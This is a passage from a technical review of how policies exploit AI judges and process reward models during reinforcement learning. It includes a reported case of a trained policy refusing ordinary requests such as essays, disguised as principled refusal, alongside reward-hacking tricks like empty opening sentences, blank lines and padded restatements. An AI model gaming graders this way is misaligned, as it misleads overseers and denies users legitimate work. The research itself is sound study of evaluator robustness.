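Wang measures the gap between judge and policy as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The gap is 2.40 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and 1.49 for the 7-billion-parameter judge paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The smaller judge's pairing had twice the depth of hacking (0.82 compared with 0.41) and reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. If the gap determined safety, that pairing should have been at least as safe as the other. A second pair chosen in advance gave the same result.

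Over all twelve pairings, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC before training and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the gap and the depth was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. These results favour the judge account, but Wang cannot formally separate it from the gap account, because the interval for the difference between the correlations reaches zero and neither AUC nor the gap clearly predicts how soon hacking starts. The pairings also share policies and judges, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

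The accounts are also hard to separate because a judge's AUC depends partly on the policy it scores. Four judges scored both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, for example, fell from 0.76 to 0.70. One plausible reason is that a better policy's wrong answers look more like right ones. If so, an improving policy could make a judge less accurate, as we would expect from the gap account, but the effect would appear as a lower AUC. Even so, the hacking was less deep with the larger policy for three of the four judges.

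A judge's size is only a rough guide to its safety. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but across families, the depth of hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. AUC was a better guide in a small blind test. Wang set aside three judges, predicted their depth of hacking from results with the others, and then trained against them. AUC ranked the three correctly, though a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

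The experiment provides the least evidence about the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. Policies fooled it almost completely, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge did no better, so the experiment could hardly show an effect of the gap between judge and policy. All the policies were tiny, and the task was grade-school arithmetic. Unusually, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction.

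It is also unclear whether the correlation holds for PRMs. Wang used general models without further training. He cites a study by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in which policies still hacked mathematics verifiers that were more accurate, especially fine-tuned ones. PRMs are fine-tuned, so a high AUC may be less reassuring for them.

The judges' own abilities do not support the claim that checking is always easier than solving. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge solved 60.5% of the held-out problems, but its AUC on the larger policy's answers was only 0.68. If it had instead solved each problem and accepted the answers that matched its own, it would have accepted about 60% of right answers. Even if it had also accepted 10% of wrong ones, its AUC would have been about 0.75. Judging without writing out its checks was therefore probably harder for this model than solving. A judge that writes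 them out step by step might do much better.

### Larger and smaller judges in other tasks

In one experiment in *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026), the policy was far weaker than every judge. The policy was a small network, not a language model, trained from scratch with GRPO to move through a graph of linked facts and collect evidence for answering questions. A judge scored each complete path 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the collected facts supported the answer. A separate language model then answered 150 test questions from the evidence.

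With a 24-billion-parameter judge, the system scored 0.697 out of 1, compared with 0.673 for an ordinary search algorithm without learning. A 128-billion-parameter judge raised the score only slightly, and with an 8-billion-parameter judge the system scored below the search algorithm. Even the smallest judge understood language far better than the policy, so the failure cannot be explained by the judge being weaker than the policy. Mikhaylov and colleagues found that the smallest judge gave the highest rewards during training and the largest gave the lowest, which suggests that false acceptances were the problem. However, the 24-billion-parameter judge's lead of 0.024 over the search algorithm is a difference of fewer than four questions, and the model that graded the answers came from the same company as all three judges.

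In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward each token (a word or piece of a word) according to the probability a second model assigns to it, so the second model doesn't have to produce a verdict. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on open-ended instructions with eight different evaluators, and two stronger judges compared its answers with those of the untrained policy.

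| Evaluator | Share of comparisons won against the untrained policy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| The untrained policy itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 70.0% |

Here an evaluator no stronger than the policy still helped, but not all of the gain came from its knowledge, since a model with random weights also produced a gain. More capable evaluators generally gave better results. Maximising this reward also moves the policy towards writing what the evaluator would write, apart from a term that depends on how varied the policy's answers are. Gorbett and Shirazi show this for a simpler version that scores whole answers. This effect is useful when the evaluator is the better writer, but it would move a policy that is already better than its evaluator in the wrong direction.

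In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a smaller judge can be enough. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on instructions with no single right answer. For every instruction, the judge checked each whole answer against a list of criteria. Only the judge changed between the runs in this table.

| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal tasks |
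|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter judge did as well as the larger ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the final answers, but this gave no advantage to the policy trained with it as the judge.

The criteria made the judge's work easier. In one of the paper's examples, a judge can check whether an answer "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" just by reading it. If the criterion asks only for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge has to know the science. Zhang and colleagues tried to write criteria that state the facts to look for, and different judges agreed with one another more often on those than on criteria that require the judge to know them, although the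 comparison included only 59 criteria of the second kind.

The 235-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria before training, using answers from four strong models. The result therefore shows that a modest judge can apply a stronger model's knowledge, so it does not help a developer whose policy is already the strongest model. The 32-billion-parameter judge was also no smaller than the policy and came from a newer generation. Training lasted only 60 steps, which gave the policy little time to find the judge's weaknesses.

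These judges also made opposite kinds of mistakes. On 100 verdicts that people checked, the 235-billion-parameter model made 16 false acceptances and one false alarm, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one false acceptance and 18 false alarms. The policies trained with them were still about equally good. This may be partly because GRPO cancels any leniency that applies equally to every answer to a prompt.

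### Mistakes that the policy and the evaluator share

Two equally accurate evaluators can differ greatly in how easily a policy exploits them, because one may share the policy's misconceptions. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 problems and gets 300 wrong. Each of two evaluators solves the same problems itself, gets 200 wrong, and accepts the policy's answer if it matches its own.

The unrelated judge's mistakes are independent of the policy's, so 60 of them fall on problems that the policy also gets wrong. If the judge reaches the same wrong answer as the policy on a fifth of those problems, it accepts 12 wrong answers. The related judge was trained on data similar to the policy's and has difficulty with the same problems, so 150 of its mistakes fall on problems that the policy gets wrong. If it reaches the same wrong answer as the policy on two-thirds of those, it accepts 100 wrong answers.

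| Judge | Problems it solves | Verdicts that are correct | False acceptance | False alarms | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80% | 85% | 4% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Related | 80% | 85% | 33% | 7% | 0.60 |

A judge's problem-solving ability and the accuracy of its verdicts do not show how many of the policy's misconceptions it shares. Training discourages the wrong answers that the judge rejects and reinforces those that both models treat as correct, so the judge wrongly accepts a growing share of the policy's errors. A larger judge from the same family would still share some of these misconceptions, which the capability gap between judge and policy does not measure.

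The experiments on related models are less clear than the arithmetic. In Gorbett and Shirazi's tests, evaluators from the policy's own family did worse than the best ones from other families, and the family's 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator did no better than its 0.5-billion-parameter one. But the best evaluator had 4 billion parameters, so size could explain much of its lead.

Wang's results point the other way. Both policies were Qwen2.5 models, so the Qwen2.5 judges were the most closely related to them. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was much harder to fool than the Llama and OLMo judges of similar size. It also had the highest AUC of the three on the policy's own answers. Mistakes the judge shares with the policy lower an AUC measured this way, but would not show up in one measured on a benchmark of other models' answers.

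Wang also tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge on wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers from policies trained against the weakest Qwen judge raised the Llama judge's false-acceptance rate little or not at all. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges were more convincing to it, with a depth of 0.07 to 0.36. The policies had learned some errors that fool only one judge and some that fool several. Most of the errors that fool several are probably ordinary, fluent mistakes, which a second judge of similar ability could also miss.

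### PRMs on solutions by reasoning models

A PRM can also fail because a policy writes differently from the models that produced the PRM's training data. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used one of Qwen's mathematics PRMs to guide four standard mathematics models and three reasoning models, with about 7 to 20 billion parameters each. At every step, each model wrote five candidate continuations, and the PRM chose one. No model was trained on the scores.

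The PRM improved the standard models, in one case raising accuracy by about 75% over the original. It did not help the reasoning models and lowered their accuracy by as much as 14%. Strong models have less room to improve, but that cannot explain a loss. Picking one of the five candidates at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so a real loss means the PRM tended to score worse continuations higher.

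Reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the cause. DeepSeekMath, one of the standard models, was also trained with it but did not learn to think at length, and the PRM did not harm its results. Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the PRM reacts to how reasoning models format their text, and they looked for evidence inside the PRM.

Simple linear formulas were fitted to predict the PRM's final score from its hidden state at each layer. For the standard models' steps, the formulas predicted almost nothing at the early layers and became more accurate only at the later ones. For the reasoning models' steps, the formula for the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Because early layers mostly carry surface information about the text, this result suggests that the PRM scored the reasoning models' steps largely on appearance.

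They then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a hidden state into thousands of separate features that each tend to respond to one kind of pattern. They found 50 features that were much more active on text from reasoning models. Ten responded to mathematical content or discourse, and the other 40 to things like blank space, punctuation and special characters.

This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that formatting caused the bad choices. Dontsov and colleagues selected the features for their ability to distinguish the two kinds of text, which obviously differ in formatting. A feature can respond to blank lines without much affecting the score. A more direct test would change only the formatting of a step and measure how much the score changes.

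Part of the problem may also be that step evaluators reject solutions that recover from an early mistake, as Lee and colleagues described. A reasoning model might write "perhaps each class gets 16 pens", then "but 3 × 16 is 48, so it must be 15". If the search discards every such guess, it interferes with the trial and error that these models rely on, even when the PRM judges every step correctly.

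Older results suggest that PRMs cope better with new problems and stronger policies than with a new way of writing. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 224 questions from science and mathematics exams released after they had compiled its base model's training data. It still chose better solutions than an outcome-trained reward model or a majority vote. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained PRMs on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then used the PRMs to select answers from two stronger policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The PRMs still helped, but the gains were smaller, which the paper attributes to training data that came from a weaker model. In both cases, the policies wrote ordinary worked solutions.

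### Weak models as critics

A weak model that cannot reliably judge an answer may still be able to suggest how to improve it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a critic can help without knowing the solution or finding every error. The critic can point out that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking, and the stronger model can use its own knowledge to revise the answer.

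They first tested this without training. The strong model answered a question, a weaker model wrote a critique of the whole answer, and the strong model revised it. The next table shows accuracy on a single attempt.

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Strong model alone | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 50.5% | 52.0% |
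| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The critic in the mathematics test solved only 40% of the problems itself. But the gain there was two problems out of 60, and the gain in science was also small. The clear improvement was in following instructions, and some of it probably came from the chance to revise rather than from the critique. Jin and colleagues did not report how well the strong model did when it revised without one.

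When the strong model had 16 attempts at each science question, it gave at least one right answer on 83.8% of the questions without critiques and 90.4% with them. Reusing a critique that had previously turned a wrong answer into a right one raised this to 92.4%, while reusing one that had done the reverse lowered it to 83.3%, cancelling the benefit of critiques. This measure also favours anything that makes a model vary its answers, because the questions are multiple-choice and one right answer in 16 is enough.

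To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model on the critiques with a method called *on-policy critique distillation*. In each round, the strong model answers the training questions and the weak model criticises every answer. The strong model then revises its answers, and the method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct.

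The strong model next serves as its own teacher. Let $y$ be its original answer to question $x$, and $f$ the critique. At each token, training compares the probabilities that the model gives when it can see the critique with those it gives when it cannot, and minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big).$$

$\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The version of the model that sees the critique stays fixed during the update, so the model learns to write as if it had already received the critique. The signal covers every token, but the weak model never gives a score, so an error in its critique can do harm only if the critique passes the filter.

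A 14-billion-parameter policy trained this way with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7% at following instructions and kept nearly all of that gain until the end of training. In science, a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic gained less, rising from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 held-out questions at its best point but finishing at 39.3%. The final figure is more reliable than the peak, which exaggerates the gain because it is the best of ten rounds chosen on the same questions used to measure success.

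The filter also limits what we can conclude from these results about weak supervision. Deciding whether a revised answer is correct requires an answer key or another reliable check, which a developer lacks when a policy becomes stronger than its evaluators. Jin and colleagues did not report a run that used the same check without the critiques, so it is uncertain how much the weak critic contributed.

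Weak models might also be useful for measuring progress, because the separate model that Setlur and colleagues use for this only has to continue the solution, not judge the step. The next table uses invented success probabilities for three such models after a right and a wrong third step in the pens problem.

| Model that continues | After the right step | After the wrong step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
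| Very strong | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Very weak | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

As with the completers that Ding and colleagues tested, the very strong model corrects the mistake and the very weak one fails after either step, so only the middling model clearly separates the two steps. With eight continuations per step, the difference measured with the very strong model would have a standard error of about 0.07, more than three times the true difference of 0.02.

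By this arithmetic, the best model for measuring progress could well be weaker than the policy. It would still bias training towards steps that a weaker model can continue. If the policy takes a shortcut that the weaker model cannot follow, the measured chance of success falls and the shortcut loses reward, even though the policy could have finished the solution from there.

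## What policies learn when they exploit the evaluator

Benchmarks test an evaluator on solutions from models that never trained on its scores. Training on those scores produces more of the solutions it overrates, so the benchmark result becomes a poorer guide to the evaluator's accuracy as training goes on.

A common training objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the policy's drift from a reference copy. The policy that maximises it is

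$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of solution $y$ to problem $x$. Suppose ordinary solutions all score 0.6, and the reference policy has one chance in a million of writing some odd text that scores 1.0. With $\beta=0.04$, the odds of the odd text grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it makes up 2% of the trained policy's output. With $\beta=0.02$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and it makes up 99.8%. A test on 3,400 solutions from the reference policy would have only a 0.3% chance of including the odd text even once. An evaluator could therefore pass such a test almost perfectly and still be useless at the end of training.

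Real policies do not reach this optimum immediately. Training can reinforce the odd text only after a policy has written it, so an exploit may appear late and then quickly become common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration of this exploitation, using scores for whole answers rather than individual steps. They used a gold-standard reward model to represent true quality and to label the training data for other reward models. When they trained a policy against one of these other models, its score from that model kept rising, but its gold-standard score eventually fell. Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

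### Changing a solution without changing its correctness

Researchers can look for an evaluator's weaknesses before training by altering solutions in ways that should not affect their scores. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) did this in *EST-PRM* with 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. A language model had planted errors in about half of the original set. The team made three kinds of change: inserting steps that restate or re-check earlier ones, reordering independent steps, and adding words such as "clearly". None was meant to alter the final answer or the soundness of the reasoning.

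The next table shows how strongly each evaluator's scores correlated with correctness before and after two of the changes. The last two columns give the share of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

| Evaluator | Correlation, original | With restatements | Reordered | Raised by restatements | Raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
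| Qwen's PRM, 7 billion | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3 critic, 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | – |

The Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs were most vulnerable to restatements, while the Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs were most vulnerable to reordering. The RLHFlow PRM looks stable mainly because its scores correlated only weakly with correctness even before the changes. Words such as "clearly" lowered the correlation by no more than 0.02 for any evaluator. Among the evaluators whose scores had a useful correlation with correctness, the critic was the most stable, although its initial correlation was lower than that of four of the PRMs.

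Shihab and colleagues also show when restatements raise an average of step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and the policy adds $m$ steps that average $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the solution's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r\big).$$

The incorrect solution to the pens problem has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.70, which average 0.70. Adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.78. So averaging removes the incentive to add steps only when the new steps score no higher than the existing average.

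Some of the drop in scores after reordering may have been justified. Human annotators checked a sample of the altered solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer coherent. The team filtered out invalid cases, but any that remained would have deserved lower scores. Shihab and colleagues also did not train a policy, so their results identify weaknesses that a policy might exploit but don't show that one would.

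### Training on a PRM's scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies against two PRMs. Each policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. The first PRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, estimates the probability of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The second, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, checks for wrong steps, and the reward was its lowest step score.

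With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." In Shihab and colleagues' tests, the same PRM had been most vulnerable to extra steps, but this policy raised its score by writing almost nothing. Testing a PRM against a list of known tricks may therefore miss the trick a policy learns in training.

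The PRM arguably made no mistake here. Its task is to find false steps, and the sentence contains none. A perfect judge of correctness would also give the sentence full marks, so making the PRM better at finding false steps would not remove the exploit. The problem is that the reward does not penalize leaving the problem unsolved.

A PRM that estimates the chance of success should be less vulnerable to this trick, because a policy that has written only an opening sentence is still unlikely to solve an AIME problem. The policy trained on the Skywork PRM instead learned to write solutions that Tiwari and colleagues describe as elaborate but flawed. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

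To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. If the policy had earned its higher scores by reasoning better, rewording should not have changed them.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, original wording | 0.641 |

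Training raised the average score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The PRM may also have rewarded the number of steps and the general plan of a solution, which rewording can leave unchanged.

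A comparison with reworded solutions from the untrained policy would show how much rewording alone lowers scores. The effect is probably small, since in a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. This suggests that style can have little effect on a PRM's scores for ordinary solutions but a large effect on its scores for the unusual solutions that training produces, although the two tests used PRMs of different sizes.

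The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than the rising scores. The policy could barely solve these problems to begin with, and 3% to 4% is about one problem in 30. Tiwari and colleagues report no control run with the answer key as the reward. Such a run might have stalled too, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails. The experiment shows that both PRMs came to give high scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong or empty, but not that they kept the policy from learning mathematics.

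### An agent that got worse at its task

The harm is clearer when the policy can already do the task. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent types commands to do household chores, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM scores each action by predicting the success that will follow. Its training targets are the average results of earlier attempts that took the same action in the same situation.

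With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then, after 400 training steps, began to fall towards 70%. The PRM's score on validation tasks kept rising. This agent lost ability it once had, so the lack of a control run matters less here than in the AIME experiment.

Choudhury names two possible causes. The agent may drift too far from the behaviour in the PRM's training data, or the PRM may have learned from too few attempts to generalise. To examine the second, he also trained PRMs on 70,000 attempts. The extra data may well have reduced the exploitation, but he gives no figure for the reduction, and for these PRMs he shows how the success rate changed but not the PRM's own scores.

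Too few attempts can also hurt performance when the policy isn't exploiting the evaluator. In another run with 10,000 attempts, the success rate fell from 64% to 32% early in training and then recovered. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the PRM, which made the agent unlearn good behaviour. A policy that kept exploiting its evaluator would probably not recover this way.

A developer who saw only the PRM's scores would have noticed nothing wrong as the success rate fell. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once exploitation began, but the scores all rose together. In ALFWorld, the game itself shows whether the agent succeeded, but many real tasks have no such check.

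### A PRM trained without labels

If a PRM's weaknesses come from its labels, different labels should lead to different exploits. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested a PRM that learned without human step labels or an answer key, using the judgments implicit in a general language model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

For each solution, the method considers every possible location of the first error. It writes a plus sign after each step before that location and a minus sign after the wrong step, then computes the probability the language model assigns to those signs. In the pens solution, where step 3 contains 45 ÷ 3 = 16, suppose the model assigns a plus a probability of 0.95 after each of steps 1 and 2, 0.30 after step 3, and 0.60 after step 4 if step 3 received a plus.

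| Proposed first error | Probability of the signs |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.63 |
| Step 4 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.11 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.16 |

Step 3 is the most plausible place. The method uses the logarithm of these products and scores about 13 solutions in one pass, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Training then rewards the PRM for choosing the places with the highest joint score.

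This procedure could also be exploited. If every solution in a batch receives the same verdict, the language model continues the pattern and assigns that verdict a high probability, whether or not it is right. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the verdicts are either "the first step is wrong" or "there is no error".

The finished PRM, trained without labels, is a mediocre evaluator on ProcessBench, where it averages an F1 of about 48. The same language model reaches about 37 when it judges one solution at a time, and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM reaches 73.5.

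This PRM worked better as a training reward than its score suggests. For comparison, the team trained a second PRM from the same language model on the same PRM800K solutions, but with the human labels. They then trained three policies with PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method, which scores a solution by roughly its lowest step score. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with three runs per setting. An asterisk marks results from the last version saved before the policy began to exploit the PRM in at least one run.

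| Policy | Answer key as reward | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed too soon to test | 48.6* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed too soon to test | 54.3 |

The two Math policies completed all 532 training steps on the unlabelled PRM's scores with no sign of exploitation. Under the label-trained PRM, the larger policy collapsed within 50 steps and the smaller after several hundred. The starred results somewhat overstate the PRMs' performance because they assume that someone stops the run in time. That would have been feasible here, because at the collapse solution length dropped sharply and the policy moved suddenly away from its reference copy.

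Qwen2.5-7B exploited both PRMs, but in different ways. Under the label-trained PRM, around step 30, it began writing blank lines or a few stray words, which scored about 0.65. In some runs it later switched to continuing the prompt's instructions, with remarks about when to box the final answer. Under the unlabelled PRM, around step 100, it began writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote only that either $2n-7=3$ or $2n-7=-3$, which scored 0.99. As with the opening sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the step that the PRM scored highly was correct.

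The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method, so either could explain the different results. To separate these effects, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM in the ordinary way on labels produced by the unlabelled PRM. With this third PRM, the policy stopped giving blank answers and instead wrote its entire solution as one long step, as a policy had in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In Gadetsky and colleagues' printed example, this step reaches the right answer.

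The labels therefore seem to determine the kind of exploit more than the training method does. The paper leaves to later work a full explanation of why the human labels led to an earlier and cruder exploit. Both PRMs learned from the same solutions, none of which were blank. The human-labelled PRM's score for blank text may be an accident of training, because such text is so unlike anything the annotators marked, but this does not seem to explain why the unlabelled PRM was exploited differently.

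Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not reliably help. With the label-trained PRM, the collapse sometimes came earlier, although Cheng and colleagues had found the same mixture stable with a different PRM.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that works through an answer in writing ought to be harder to fool than one that outputs only a number. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as sources of reward. The study used general instructions and scores for whole answers, so its results do not directly cover step scores.

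The design followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120B, graded answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from these grades. Score-only judges of up to 14 billion parameters predicted the grade directly. Reasoning judges of up to 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then were trained further to match its grades. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge graded the results.

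In the table, agreement is 100 when a judge always matches the gold standard and 0 when it matches no more often than chance. Liu and colleagues measured it before any policy trained on the judge.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14 billion | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| Score only with written criteria, 14 billion | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
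| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | kept rising |
| Reasoning without imitation, 8 billion | 86.0 | exploitation as with score-only judges |
| Brief reasoning, 8 billion | 79.9 | more severe exploitation than with longer reasoning |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome of training. The 14-billion-parameter score-only judge agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies exploited it and their gold-standard scores collapsed. Giving the score-only judge a list of criteria for each instruction raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge but did not prevent this. Larger score-only judges delayed the decline, as larger reward models did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

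The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The brief judge wrote about 43 tokens per answer on average, and the full 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980. A version that wrote about 200 gave results between the two.

The gold standard's scores suggested that the full reasoning judges had solved the problem. The policies' scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. Liu and colleagues suspected from this late jump that the policies had found a trick, so they read more than 100 answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

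The policy had learned to deceive the judge. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success, and surrounded each refusal with text that made refusing look like the right response. The gold-standard judge rated these answers highly, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to target this pattern.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had also learned to mislead the judge. Policies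 trained from the two Qwen models did not score as high on this benchmark, so the deception's success depends partly on the starting model.

The imitation stage may explain why the reasoning judges led to this result. A judge that has copied the gold standard's reasoning probably shares many of its weaknesses, so an answer that fools the small judge is likely to fool the large one. Without imitation, policies found tricks that worked on their own judge but not on the gold standard. However, imitation cannot explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too. Some tricks evidently work on judges with different training, which fits Wang's finding that answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges were also more convincing to a Llama judge.

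A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, unless people also read its answers. The same applies to any experiment in which one language model grades a policy trained on another's scores. In mathematics, checking against an answer key would have exposed the refusals immediately, but essays and advice have no answer key.

OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that during reinforcement learning, its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Such graders cannot reward reasoning for sounding convincing, but they also cannot serve as process evaluators of that reasoning.

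## Combining a fallible evaluator with other checks

A developer can work on the evaluator itself by filtering its training labels, correcting for its known error rates, or having it report its uncertainty. They can also add a check that fails in different ways, such as an answer key, a second model that reviews the evaluator's criticisms, or new labels on the policy's own solutions. The choice of check depends mainly on whether a program can verify the final answers.

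### Step scores as a fallback

When an answer key is available, step scores are most useful on problems where every attempt fails, so outcome rewards give the policy no training signal. *VeriGate* uses step scores only on these problems. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.

- If some answers are right and some are wrong, training is ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards, and the PRM plays no part.
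- If all eight are right, the policy learns nothing from the problem, as in GRPO.
- If all eight are wrong, a PRM scores every step, and its scores replace the outcome rewards.

In the last case, step $j$ of solution $i$ gets credit for its own score and for the scores of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ and $S_i$ is the number of steps. The trainer subtracts the average of these sums over all steps of all eight solutions and divides by their standard deviation, so each step has its own advantage.

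The fallback applies to a large share of problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems, and it still failed every attempt on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO. The next table shows that policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH with scores from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. "Always" means the PRM's scores were the only reward.

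| How the step scores were used | Always | Only when every answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all step scores, one reward per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of later step scores, one advantage per step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Outcome rewards alone gave 24.8%. Restricting the PRM to failed groups therefore made a much larger difference than how its scores were combined. Adding the outcome reward to the step scores on every problem, without a gate, gave no consistent benefit at any weight tried.

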